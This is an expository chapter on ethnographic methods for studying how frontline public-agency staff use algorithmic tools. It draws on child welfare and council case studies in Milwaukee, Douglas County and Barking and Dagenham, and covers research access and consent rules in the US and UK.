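# Ethnographic Methods for Studying Algorithmic Decision-Making in Street-Level Public Agencies

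## Why researchers watch frontline workers use algorithmic tools

Public agencies now use computer-generated scores, ratings and draft texts when they make decisions about individual people, such as whether a family needs a visit, which jobseeker gets a training place, or how much to pay a foster parent. The output usually goes to an employee who meets these people or handles their files before a decision is made. Ethnographers of algorithmic decision-making study what these employees do with the output. A researcher spends months in an agency, sits in on meetings where staff discuss cases, takes notes, and later interviews some of them about what happened.

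### Discretion at the front line

Most of this research builds on an idea that predates the software, which Lipsky (1980) set out in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He wrote about schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices, where staff deal with the public directly and have wide latitude in handing out benefits and penalties. He called these staff street-level bureaucrats. A plainer term is frontline worker, meaning a public employee or contractor who deals with individual cases and has some freedom in applying the rules. Discretion is the room a frontline worker has to judge a case within law, policy and the available resources.

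*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) uses speeding to explain how frontline workers shape policy. If police officers on a certain road ignore drivers who are only slightly over the limit, the effective limit there is higher than the posted one, although no legislature voted for the change. Lipsky claims that much of public policy comes about in this way. Workers' decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty and pressure add up to the policy that citizens encounter. Workers need those devices because their caseloads are too large for the individual attention that their training recommends, so they learn to recognise types of case and process each type accordingly.

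Lipsky discussed the argument that the way welfare is administered keeps down the number of people who seek it, and noted that welfare workers do not usually tell anyone not to apply. Researchers can see the result in take-up statistics, but to explain it they have to find out what the workers do all day. Lipsky also foresaw automation as one response to public discontent with these services, and doubted that society was ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

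### Odd cases and software

Alkhatib and Bernstein, two computer scientists at Stanford, applied Lipsky's idea to software. They use the term "street-level algorithm" for a system that interacts directly with people and makes decisions about them. They argue that a frontline worker who meets an unusual case can consider what the rule is for and adjust its boundaries before deciding, while a trained classifier applies boundaries already set by its training. Someone may correct the classifier later with feedback or new data, but only after it has decided the unusual case.

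Facebook's handling of breastfeeding photographs shows how people and software treat new cases differently. Facebook allowed these photographs after mothers protested in 2008 against its action on their pictures. Its moderators soon had to decide whether the exception still held if the baby was not feeding or the child was much older. They debated these questions as the pictures arrived, whereas the nudity-detection software that Facebook later adopted sorted pictures according to its earlier training. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that larger training sets would help less than one might hope, because the difficult cases are rare combinations of circumstances, and ten or a hundred times more data might add only one more example.

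Alkhatib and Bernstein base their argument on case studies of video monetisation, online piecework and bail, and they do not count how often workers actually rethink a rule. Lipsky gives reasons to expect that busy workers often do not. The bail case also complicates the contrast between workers and algorithms, because a judge receives the software's recommendation and then decides. Whether an unusual defendant gets fresh thought depends on what the judge does with the recommendation, which researchers have to observe. Alkhatib and Bernstein themselves cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found court staff dragging their feet over such tools, gaming them and criticising them openly.

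Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can operate other software, fit the 2019 contrast less neatly. A model told to "have a look at the proposals" has to work out what that requires in the case at hand. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, argue that such systems exercise discretion themselves, without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. They gave ten models, most of them small or since superseded, simulated files from four public services. Under open-ended prompts, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced a document or a self-chosen task in 18.7%. When asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the main records in only half of them. A tidy summary in a case file is therefore weak evidence that a person or program reviewed the case. In child welfare, *The Promises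 and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that LLMs on their own did not replicate the iterative discussion and procedure through which caseworkers reach decisions.

Staff may also use these newer tools with little guidance. Kozachek and Srivastava cite a survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% said generative AI was used in their area of work and 32% said there was clear guidance on it.

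Fieldwork needs a broad definition of an algorithmic tool, one that covers any system that turns case data into a score, category, recommendation, alert or draft text. A scored questionnaire counts if software computes the result. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that agency staff recognised their tools as assessments, a familiar part of social work, and did not readily identify the automated parts that frustrated them. A researcher who asked these staff only about "algorithms" might therefore have learned very little.

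### Two offices with the same figures

Why not simply compare scores with decisions? An invented example shows the difficulty. Two offices each handle 100 referrals in a month. Software gives every referral a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a future event, such as a child's removal from home. Both offices end the month with these figures:

| | Investigated | Not investigated |
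|---|---|---|
| High score | 18 | 2 |
| Lower score | 6 | 74 |

In both offices, decisions match scores in 92 cases out of 100. Workers in the first office open the score before they discuss a referral, and a high score often determines the decision. Workers in the second read the referral, phone the school, decide, and enter their decision without ever opening the tab that shows the score. Their decisions still match the scores because the workers and the software use many of the same facts, such as earlier referrals and the child's age.

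A month of faulty scores would change who gets investigated in the first office but not in the second. The eight mismatches in the first office are cases where workers overrode the score, while those in the second are coincidences. An auditor with only the table could not tell which office was which. Access logs might show whether anyone opened the score, and a sudden change to the software might reveal whether decisions changed with it. Even then, a record that someone opened the score would not show whether it affected the conversation that followed.

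*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) shows how much a researcher can learn from records alone. It studies homelessness services in which caseworkers could place a client in scarce transitional housing or in an emergency shelter, the default. No rigid manual existed for the period, so the researchers used short decision trees to model the system's rules of thumb. They treated the trees' prediction as the choice a typical worker would have made, and any departure from it as discretion. The method can cover every case on file, which no observer can do. But it counts a worker who thinks hard about a client and reaches the usual answer as having used no discretion, and it would give the same result for the two invented offices if their files were identical.

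Experiments have a different weakness. Saxena and Guha point out that most studies of people working with AI are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms, away from the policies, deadlines and shortages that affect an agency's decisions. Kozachek and Srivastava, however, kept their simulated files static because interruptions in a live office, such as a colleague's reply or a changed deadline, make it impossible to tell afterwards what prompted an action. Researchers who go into offices give up that control to observe the interruptions.

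Ethnography is research based on sustained presence where people work or live, and it usually combines observation, conversation and documents. The conversations are often semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares topics but can vary the order, wording and follow-up questions. Interviews yield accounts, which are what people say about how or why someone made a decision, as distinct from what the researcher observed. A worker might sincerely say "we look at the score", but researchers disagree about how much they can infer about practice from such a statement. A study that includes both observations and accounts can at least compare them.

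### The Milwaukee agency

The running example is a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, which *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) places in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. It is a private non-profit that provides services under contract to the state's Department of Children and Families. The agency served about 900 families and 1,300 children when *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) described it.

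The agency handles only the middle of a case. State employees investigate allegations of abuse or neglect and refer a family to the agency once they have substantiated them. An algorithm helps the state's hotline staff choose which calls to investigate, and the researchers had no access to that step. At the other end, the courts decide whether a child goes home, is adopted or gets a legal guardian, and agency staff can only recommend. In between, the staff work with four tools:

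- **CANS** (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) is a mandatory questionnaire about a child, whose computed result bears on services, the level of foster care and the foster parents' pay.
- **7ei** (Seven Essential Ingredients) is the agency's own tool, with which a team scores a case on seven aspects of trauma and care and follows the scores over time.
- **AST** (Anti Sex-Trafficking Response) is a mandatory checklist of warning signs that obliges the team to refer a child to a specialist unit once the signs pass a threshold.
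- **LPS** (Legal Permanency Status) is a mandatory rating of a child's current placement, together with the obstacles to a permanent home.

Some of these tools use very simple computation. On the AST checklist, three "At-Risk" indicators, or one from the more serious categories, trigger the referral. The checklist can move a teenager from one case manager to another, but a study confined to machine learning would have left it out.

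Two papers report the fieldwork. In both, the first author observed two kinds of meeting. Planning meetings take place within 45 days of a case's arrival and last 90 minutes. Permanency consultations deal with getting the child into a permanent home. They last an hour and take place at about five, ten and fifteen months, and later.

| | Saxena and colleagues | Saxena and Guha |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 | 2023 |
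| Length of fieldwork | Eight months (August 2019 to March 2020) | Two years |
| Planning meetings | 15 | 25 |
| Permanency consultations | 40 | 55 |
| All meetings | 55 | 80 |
| Interviews | 20 | 20 |
| Tools analysed | All four | CANS and 7ei |
| Main interest | Each tool's effect on discretion | The tools' effect on practice, the agency and its decisions |

The papers do not support adding the columns together for a total of 135 meetings and 40 interviews, because the researchers do not say in either methods section whether the later counts include the earlier ones. Saxena and Guha place their study in the same broader child welfare system as the earlier one and explain how its focus differs. Saxena lists the two as separate studies but also does not say whether the counts overlap.

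The two papers probably analyse the same set of interviews, though they do not establish this. Their participant tables match in all 20 rows on sex, job title and years of experience. If the team had interviewed the same people again a year or more later, the years of experience should have risen. The second paper's interview findings are therefore not safe to treat as independent confirmation of the first's. Together, the papers cover at least 80 meetings and at least 20 interviews.

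### From a seat in the room to a claim about a system

Studies like these have to get from what one person saw in a meeting to a statement about how an agency, or a whole class of agencies, makes decisions. LPS makes a compact illustration. On paper the tool is central to permanency consultations. Someone who had watched 40 of them might want to assert any of the following, and each statement reaches further than the one above it:

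1. In 35 of the 40 consultations, the team turned to LPS towards the end, to complete a required rating.
2. The rating did not steer the discussion.
3. Staff regard LPS as paperwork.
4. The rating makes little difference to what happens to the child.
5. Mandatory rating tools do not guide child welfare work.

Saxena and colleagues report the count of 35, which depends on permission to be in the room and on field notes, the researcher's written record of what happened. The first author took these notes during each meeting, then wrote a debriefing document within 30 minutes. The agency's database could hold 40 completed ratings without showing when in the hour the team filled them in.

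The researcher can say that the rating did not steer the discussion only after examining each consultation as an episode, a bounded stretch of observed work in which staff discuss one case and use, mention or pass over a tool. Completing the rating late suggests that it did not steer the discussion but does not rule out influence, because a team that knows it must rate the placement before leaving may talk about the placement for that reason.

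Researchers learn what staff think of LPS from interviews, and the evidence is mixed. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees were indifferent to how the agency ran the tool, and one supervisor let the consultants score it "however they like". But eight interviewees credited it with creating some urgency about finding children a permanent home. The participant table lists only six of the 20 as using LPS in their daily work, so a good part of the indifference must come from people who leave the rating to someone else.

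Observing the meeting does not show what happens to the child. To connect that outcome with the rating, a researcher would have to follow cases through the case records (the agency's stored notes, forms, scores and logged decisions) and into court. Even a perfect study of Milwaukee would not be enough to support a claim about mandatory tools in general. That claim needs evidence from agencies with other tools, courts and staff, or a reason to think that whatever made LPS an afterthought in Milwaukee is also at work elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues suggest one possible cause, which is that staff use the form to rate progress towards an outcome that judges and district attorneys control.

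## Getting access to agencies, meetings and systems

Fieldwork in a public agency depends on several permissions from different gatekeepers, the people or bodies that can grant, limit or withdraw a researcher's access. Researchers who sat in on the Milwaukee consultations could see how teams handled the LPS rating, but not what happened to the children afterwards.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers may ask for access to the organisation, its meetings, its case records and the tool. Senior managers usually control access to the organisation. Their approval lets a researcher approach staff, but the supervisor who runs a meeting can still exclude the researcher. Case records contain confidential facts about families, so the agency's lawyers and data protection staff also have a say, and the law limits what even a willing manager can release.

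Access to the tool means access to the model, the data behind it and the documents that explain it. A private vendor often controls all of these, and the agency may not have them to share. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 16 people at three US agencies, most of whom lead those agencies or develop and assess their AI tools. Some complained that procurement contracts gave vendors little reason to be open about how they had built and tested their models. Even a researcher whom such an agency trusts may learn no more about the model than the agency knows.

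Researchers can get permission for one of the four without the others. In the English West Midlands, a data ethics committee advises the police on their analytical tools. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) explains that the committee meets in private, but the police commissioner's office publishes the committee's papers and minutes. An outsider can therefore read about a police tool without attending the meeting where it was discussed. In Milwaukee, the researchers could attend the meetings but could not see the state's hotline algorithm.

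### Three routes in

Saxena and Guha gained access through a partnership with the Milwaukee agency, which could let them into its own meetings but not those of the state department that contracts it. They worked with the caseworkers to diagram the life of a case, marking where each algorithm is used and which part of the process the researchers could observe. Besides the hotline algorithm, the state department runs one that estimates the risk of re-entry into the system for every case. Because the researchers saw only cases that the state had already referred, they could not see whom the hotline score had helped to screen out. But the partnership kept them in one place long enough to see many cases at different stages.

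Researchers gained access to child welfare screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, through an experiment. The county's human services department was testing a risk score for incoming reports of child maltreatment. It randomly assigned its screening teams to see the score or work without it, and agreed to video-record the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses the recordings to examine how staff talked about the score, which rarely changed their decisions. The county recorded 52 meetings but saved only 41 properly. The transcripts of those 41 meetings cover 207 reports.

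The county's data-use agreement bars the researchers from sharing the transcripts and requires them to store the files on a secure server at Cornell University and destroy them when the agreement ends. These terms protect families whose troubles staff discussed in detail. They also prevent anyone outside the team from checking a quotation against the conversation around it, and the team itself will be unable to do so once the transcripts are destroyed. Eiermann and colleagues have published their analysis code and a description of how they coded the transcripts, so others can examine the procedure, though they cannot read the transcripts themselves.

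In late 2019 the London Borough of Barking and Dagenham invited the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up and funds, to study the council's use of data. According to the institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), the two signed a memorandum of understanding at the outset to establish the study's independence, and the institute took no money from the council or its suppliers. They agreed that the research would run from mid-May to mid-September 2020.

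| | Milwaukee | Douglas County | Barking and Dagenham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Partnership with a contracted agency | Randomised trial | Invitation from the council |
| Organisation | Two years in one agency | The county's screening teams | Four months, online |
| Meetings | 80 observed | 52 recorded, 41 usable | 14 observed |
| Case records | Not among the study's sources | Details that staff discussed on tape | Some computer-generated case summaries |
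| Tool | Agency tools in use, but not the hotline algorithm | Type of model and number of predictors known | Demonstrations by users, but no definitions of the risk factors |

None of the three routes is best for every purpose. The trial let the researchers see what people said word for word and compare teams with and without the score, but only in one type of meeting. The partnership let a researcher return to the same agency for two years and ask team leaders afterwards about anything puzzling. The invitation gave access to people in the widest range of jobs, from councillors to social workers, but for the shortest time.

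### The Barking and Dagenham study

The council had bought OneView, a system that the private company Xantura developed and supplied as a subcontractor to the consultancy EY. OneView matched records from five departments: adult social care, children's social care, housing, revenue and benefits, and education. The researchers saw 49 data-sharing agreements, which together listed 1,418 data items that the council could pass to the system.

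The Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 97 individual interviews with 72 people, and five group interviews with two to five people each. Its researchers also observed 14 online meetings, watched seven users demonstrate their software over screen share, and collected internal documents. Of the individual interviews, 29 were with technical staff, 22 with frontline staff, 21 with senior leaders, 14 with policy and strategy staff, and 11 with councillors, suppliers and partners. Because fewer than a quarter were with frontline staff, who dealt directly with residents, the study is stronger on how a council introduces a system than on how caseworkers use one from day to day.

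The researchers concentrated on three of OneView's outputs. One was the case summary, a generated text about a person or family with headings such as causes for concern and possible interventions. Staff who met families early and knew little about them thought the summaries could be useful. Most of the frontline interviewees in children's social care did not value them. Social workers handling more serious cases already had fuller information, and often could not tell where a statement in a summary came from. One interviewee found that the summary of a family the service knew well did not mention domestic violence, the risk the service was then considering. Others felt uneasy about seeing a family's debts when they had come to discuss something else.

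The predictive alerts were emails notifying a team that the model had predicted an event such as homelessness or the escalation of a child's case. In one children's service, OneView sent an alert only if it put the probability of statutory intervention above 80% and a triggering event, such as exclusion from school, had occurred. But before the fieldwork began, the council had paused the alerts in children's social care in January 2020 and in housing and adult social care in April. The researchers could therefore ask staff what they remembered and watch them discuss particular predictions, but could not observe them handling alerts during an ordinary working week.

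One of those discussions concerned a family whose case OneView predicted would escalate. The social workers were preparing to close the case, and nothing in the summary explained the prediction. In June 2020 the researchers also heard about a test in which the council's implementation team planned to identify 33 families who were unknown to services but might later need intervention. The test stopped after nine families because frontline workers objected that they already knew all of them. The implementation team considered the nine correctly identified, since seven had received support in the past but no longer did. The two groups disagreed about what "known" meant, and an accuracy rate based on either definition would have hidden that disagreement.

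Staff thought much better of the COVID-19 module, which helped them decide whom to call during the first lockdown. The council's list of people shielding from the virus had more than 8,000 names, and the module gave priority to residents with the most risk factors. Two managers explained that residents with ten vulnerabilities came first. Callers could also tell residents why they were ringing.

The institute concludes that staff trust a system more when its purpose and reasoning are clear. The interviews fit this conclusion, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of clarity because the systems also differed in other ways. The COVID-19 module's task was easier than predicting harm to a child, the pandemic made an unexpected call from the council easy to explain, and the module was in daily use while the alerts were off. The institute did not assess the accuracy of the predictions or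 their effect on residents, and it interviewed no residents about them.

### What the online format and the delay cost

The researchers offered to postpone because of the pandemic, but their contacts at the council wanted to go ahead, so the fieldwork moved online. To avoid burdening busy staff, the team relied on these contacts to say whom it could approach. This was considerate during an emergency, but it gave the council more influence over the sample.

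It also narrowed what the researchers could observe. On a video call, an observer sees whoever speaks and whatever someone shares, but misses the remark to a colleague afterwards and the window that a social worker has open on another screen. In the 14 meetings, staff developed, shaped or discussed predictive analytics, whereas in Milwaukee the researcher sat in on routine case meetings. The screen-sharing sessions showed what the software looked like, but staff may use it differently under pressure than when demonstrating it to a visitor.

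The Ada Lovelace Institute published its report in July 2024, nearly four years after the fieldwork ended. By then the council had bought the platform again by a different method and changed the business case for it. The council's chief executive writes in a foreword that the procurement, ethics and information governance documents the researchers analysed are out of date. The study had also contributed to changes at the council, which had adopted some of the institute's interim recommendations. The institute therefore addresses its recommendations to other councils.

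How much a delay matters depends on the finding. A description of OneView's features in 2020 is now out of date, but a social worker's reason for refusing to rely on an unexplained warning may apply to later systems too. The Douglas County findings have a similar problem because, as Eiermann and colleagues acknowledge, the county has updated its tool since the recordings and its screening teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic.

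### Scavenging from outside

Some researchers get little or no official access. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studied the people behind music recommendation systems, told Jerzak (2023) that companies are very hard to get into and have little incentive to admit outsiders. His field sites included offices and conferences, as well as climbing gyms, waiting rooms and YouTube videos, according to an article on CASTAC's anthropology blog (2023).

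Seaver calls this approach "scavenging" in his 2017 article *Algorithms as Culture*, which the blog inkdroid (2018) quotes and summarises. He combined off-the-record conversations with engineers, press releases and his contacts' social media posts. Some interviewees repeated their company's official position, while others relaxed after several interviews. At conferences, he listened to people from different firms compare their work as far as confidentiality allowed. The idea draws on Gusterson, who studied the culture of nuclear weapons scientists.

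His argument depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company can hide the exact settings of an algorithm on a given day, but it cannot hide the whole culture of the people who build such systems, because they talk, publish and change jobs. Seaver also advises researchers to record how they obtained each piece of information, which he calls the texture of access. A non-disclosure agreement, for example, limits access but also shows what an organisation wants to protect and from whom.

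Scavenging has limits in an agency that holds confidential cases. A caseworker who talks out of turn may expose a family that never agreed to take part, whereas the risk with an engineer is giving away an employer's secret. Staff often must not repeat the details that would best explain a decision. Even a worker who leaves out every name can offer only an account of how the team uses its tool. Researchers can learn a lot from outside about the software, its vendor and the policy behind it, but they need permission to observe a team deciding a case.

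Some researchers can scavenge better than others. CASTAC reports that Seaver recognised that he resembled many of the developers he studied, who were mostly white American men in their thirties, and that this affected how he entered the field.

### Leaders, documents and registers

Interviews with agency leaders can explain why an agency adopted a tool. Kawakami and colleagues followed the anthropologist Laura Nader's 1972 call to "study up", meaning to study people who hold power as well as those who live with its effects. Their interviewees described pressure from courts and vendors that a caseworker might never see. Leaders were a less reliable source on frontline opinion. The reasons that leaders and developers gave for workers' worries about AI did not match the workers' own, although the study included only two frontline workers and two of their managers.

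Procurement papers show what an agency expected before it used the tool. In Barking and Dagenham, a December 2018 report put the cost of the OneView contract at £1.025 million over four years and forecast savings of £1.2 million by the third year. An internal document from a year later predicted that staff would need 5.4 hours instead of six to gather information and write notes for a case. Two months after that, another document forecast that writing case notes and processing applications would take 40% less effort. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no explanation of the figures in either document.

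Documents also give researchers a rule to compare with practice. The council had specified that officers in some teams should open OneView at the start of every case. One manager said that reading the summaries was compulsory, while another was not pushing staff to use them. The institute could not establish how widely staff followed the procedure. A longer stay with the teams, or access to the system's logs, might have helped it find out.

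If an agency does not share its documents voluntarily, a researcher can often use freedom of information law to request them. In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a council for information it holds, and the council normally has 20 working days to reply. It can withhold personal data and sometimes commercially sensitive material, so requests work better for contracts, training guides and impact assessments than for case files or a vendor's model.

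Public registers of algorithms take less effort but may be incomplete. The UK government maintains a repository where public bodies describe their tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In July 2024 the institute was still calling on the government to make these records mandatory and extend the requirement to local authorities. At that date, a council that was absent from the repository could still have had such a tool.

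### Who says yes, and on what terms

Most agencies that researchers contact may never reply. Kawakami and colleagues identified 19 US agencies that were using, had used or were considering AI tools, and wrote to senior people at each. Contacts at four replied, and three agencies took part. The team had found all 19 through agency websites and news articles, so the list left out agencies that had attracted no publicity. The contacts decided which of their colleagues the researchers met, and the researchers met frontline staff at only one agency.

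The agencies in the three main examples were also unusually willing. Barking and Dagenham had won national awards for its use of data and asked for the study. Douglas County was prepared to test its tool in a randomised trial, and the Milwaukee agency had developed its own tool. An agency being sued over its software would probably have declined all three arrangements, so published fieldwork may understate how badly these tools can go wrong. Because Barking and Dagenham volunteered, the distrust there is also hard to dismiss as the result of choosing a bad case.

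Introductions also affect which agencies researchers study. In the acknowledgements to *Datafication of Government*, a doctoral thesis on data-driven social services in the UK, Titus (2023) thanks many people for helping to negotiate fieldwork access, including a colleague at a university research centre, members of an association of local government researchers, someone at the Local Government Association and a baroness. A student without such contacts might have studied different offices.

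Researchers still depend on their hosts after gaining access. The leader of the West Midlands project, Marion Oswald, also chairs the data ethics committee that the project evaluated. The police commissioner's office appointed Oswald as chair and was a partner in the research. Oswald and colleagues state this openly, and a public research council funded the work. The connection probably made the 26 interviews easier to arrange, but people may hesitate to criticise a committee to a team led by its chair, so readers should check interviewees' praise against the published minutes before relying on it.

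Hosts often want to see the draft. Barking and Dagenham could read the report and comment on it, while the Ada Lovelace Institute kept editorial control. The council could therefore point out mistakes but not remove findings it disliked. It argued its own case in its foreword, which credited OneView with saving hundreds of hours of staff time each month. The institute had found no evidence in 2020 that the system's summaries or predictions improved overall outcomes for services or residents.

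The vendor caused more difficulty than the council did. During the fieldwork, the researchers asked both the council and Xantura to define the risk factors in OneView, such as "disruptive" or "risky" behaviour, and never received the definitions. In October 2023, three years after the interviews, EY and Xantura withdrew their own and their employees' consent to take part. The researchers had interviewed four people from EY and one from Xantura, ten interviews in all. The institute removed the quotations and analysis that it could attribute directly to them, including details of how the system worked, how the companies dealt with bias and how they had planned to evaluate it.

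The memorandum of understanding could not prevent this, because only the institute and the council had signed it. The report's remaining information about the two companies comes from council staff, council documents and public sources such as webinars and an archived web page. In effect, a team with official access had to fall back on scavenging. The report shows that social workers did not understand the risk factors, but it does not explain how Xantura had defined them. The institute wrote to the five employees to explain that their employers had withdrawn consent on their behalf.

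## Consent from workers, teams and the families they discuss

Like the withdrawal by EY and Xantura, a case meeting raises the question of who may agree for whom, and it involves more people. A manager can let a researcher into the room, but each person at the table still has a say in whether the researcher studies them. The family being discussed is often absent and may not know about the study.

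### Four separate permissions

Managers give permission on the agency's behalf, which lets a researcher enter the building and hear confidential business but does not commit any employee to taking part. The committee that gives ethics approval, in the United States an institutional review board (IRB), judges whether the risks are reasonable and the plans for consent and confidentiality are sound, but it does not consent on a worker's behalf. A worker's own consent covers only that worker's words and actions, so it does not cover a mother's psychiatric history, even if the worker reads it aloud.

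Family members may consent to the study, refuse, or never hear of it. If they never hear of it, the researcher needs another justification for using what staff reveal about them, such as an ethics committee's decision to waive consent.

*Researching Social Work Practice Close Up* (Ferguson, 2014) describes an English study that obtained all four permissions. The researcher accompanied 24 social workers to 87 encounters with children and families, 71 of them home visits. Senior managers in two local authorities allowed access to their staff, but each social worker decided whether to take part. Parents signed consent forms and could decline even if their social worker had agreed. The university and both authorities gave ethical approval.

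### US rules and the absent family

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research that federal departments conduct or support. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Officials of an institution can block a study that its IRB has approved, but they cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved.

The rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information by interacting with the person and then uses it, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information." The second case requires no contact with the person. Private information includes facts that people give for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as those in a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or can readily find out, whose it is.

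Suppose a caseworker tells colleagues that a named mother has missed three drug tests. A researcher who writes this down beside the mother's name has made her a human subject. If the note reads only "parent missed appointments", reviewers could disagree about whether she is one. One might argue that she became a subject when the researcher heard her name and history, because the definition covers obtaining information as well as using it. Another might argue that she is not a subject, because the study is about the staff and keeps nothing that identifies a family. The first reading is closer to the definition's wording, and a cautious researcher would plan for it.

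The rule exempts some research from most of its requirements, but a study of case meetings is unlikely to qualify. Interviews can be exempt if, for example, the notes do not identify anyone. Observation can be exempt only if the behaviour is public, which a confidential meeting is not. Since every part of an exempt study must fit an exempt category, a researcher who adds observation of closed meetings to exempt interviews will normally need IRB review for the whole project.

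The IRB can then waive consent for the family. Under the general provision, it must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations;
- the researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- the researcher could not practicably use the information in a form that does not identify people;
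- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- subjects will receive further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A second provision covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials conduct or have to approve. The IRB must find that the study fits this description and that the researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver, but it does not have to find that the risk is minimal. The Milwaukee agency is a private contractor, so to use this provision there, a researcher would first have to show that state or local officials had authority over the research.

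Both provisions depend on the word "practicably", which the rule does not define. A researcher could ask families for consent through their caseworkers. This would be slow, but that is a weak reason to leave people out of a decision about their own records. A better reason not to ask is that families in conflict with the agency may be the most likely to refuse, and their cases may be the ones where staff argue most about a score.

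Children have further protection in research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports. Parents normally have to give permission, but an IRB can waive this where it is not a reasonable requirement, and the regulation gives neglected or abused children as an example. The IRB must then provide another suitable safeguard, and the waiver must be consistent with other law. For children who are wards of the state, the IRB must require an independent advocate for each child if the research carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. Whether a study needs these advocates therefore depends largely on how the IRB rates the risk of a leak. A leak could seriously harm a foster child, but careful notes make that harm improbable, and the definition of minimal risk covers both the probability and the magnitude of harm.

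### UK rules on ethics review and personal data

In the UK, ethics review is separate from data protection. Section 113 of the *Care Act 2014* requires the Health Research Authority (HRA), a public body that oversees research ethics committees, to publish guidance on when good practice calls for approval by a committee it recognises. According to the HRA's *Social care research*, its social care committees expect to review studies whose participants are families, or both adults and children, and studies involving people who lack mental capacity. A university committee that follows the Economic and Social Research Council's ethics framework can review most other social care research.

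Because this guidance refers to participants, a study of staff might go to a university committee even if the staff discuss families all day. It is a matter of judgement whether a family that is only talked about counts as a participant, but a committee that treats the family as absent from the study has probably missed the main risk. In its 2015–16 report, published by the HRA, the Social Care Research Ethics Committee recorded only three reviews under its lighter procedure and said that most social care research raises material ethical issues.

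Data protection law also requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, which is separate from consent to take part in research. According to HRA guidance, a university can seek consent as the ethical condition for joining a study while telling people that its lawful basis for processing their data is a task in the public interest. Data about health, ethnicity or sex life need a further condition, which research can meet if the processing is necessary, in the public interest and subject to safeguards.

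*When is consent appropriate?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, advises against consent as a lawful basis where an organisation, such as an employer or public authority, has power over the person. LOTI's *Guide for local authorities on consent in data protection* (2025), written for London councils, adds that residents may feel unable to refuse because they depend on council services. Even though consent is unlikely to be the lawful basis, researchers should still tell people what will happen to their data when asking them to take part, as UKRI, the UK's public research funder, recommends in its *GDPR FAQs* (2020).

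The HRA states that researchers must satisfy the common law duty of confidentiality as well as have a lawful basis. The University of Oxford's *GDPR Guidance* gives two ways to meet the duty in health and care research. The person can consent, or the researcher can obtain "section 251 support", a procedure that sets the duty aside in England and Wales. A consent form signed by a social worker neither gives the family's consent nor provides section 251 support.

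According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), all of that Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026. They allow more flexibility in obtaining consent for scientific research, according to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*, a summary by the law firm RPC. In *Research, Archiving and Statistics Provisions* (2026), a consultation on revised research guidance that ran from 27 February to 5 May, the ICO asked for views on a new exemption from telling people about the reuse of their data where this would take disproportionate effort. The exemption could matter for families in old case files, but it concerns only notice and would not by itself satisfy the duty of confidentiality.

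### Saying no in front of a manager

The Common Rule requires researchers to ask for consent in circumstances that minimise coercion or undue influence, and to explain that refusing carries no penalty. Workers may doubt this assurance if the manager who approved the study also chairs the meeting and writes their appraisals. A researcher who asks "Is everyone happy for me to stay?" will probably hear no objection, but this silence is weak evidence of consent.

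A better test of consent is whether a worker could refuse without the manager finding out. The researcher can write to each person several days ahead, take replies privately and give the manager no list of names. If someone refuses, the researcher attends as planned and leaves that person's contributions out of the notes, so the worker does not have to miss a meeting that is usually part of the job.

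This arrangement protects workers from appearing in the study, but a stranger still listens to them. If someone objects to that, the researcher can respect the objection only by staying away. A team could agree that the researcher will stay away whenever anyone refuses, but the manager would notice the absence and might wonder who had refused. Milwaukee supervisors each manage six to eight case managers, so guessing would not be hard. The researcher could make it harder by also missing some meetings chosen at random.

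A low refusal rate does not prove that people felt free to refuse. No parent turned the researcher away at the door on any of Ferguson's 71 home visits. All of these parents had already agreed through their social workers, and other families had declined at that earlier stage. But a parent with a social worker on the doorstep may hesitate to change their mind. One mother allowed the observation but refused to have the conversation recorded, which is better evidence of a real choice than the 70 visits where no one refused anything.

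### Latecomers, long studies and withdrawal

Even careful researchers will not be able to brief everyone in advance. The Milwaukee planning meetings bring together staff from case management, permanency planning, family preservation and licensing, and the researchers also met external consultants at the agency. When someone arrives late or unannounced, the researcher can stop writing, explain the study at the next pause and ask whether the person objects, preferably in the corridor rather than in front of a manager.

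Consent given at the start of a study can also become outdated. Saxena and Guha report that most case managers at the agency leave within two years, which is how long their fieldwork lasted. A researcher who collected consent only at the start would later be observing many people who had never given it. Ethnographers also normally adjust their research questions as new insights emerge, as Saxena and colleagues did. A worker who agreed to a study of how tools support the team may feel differently about one that examines misuse of those tools.

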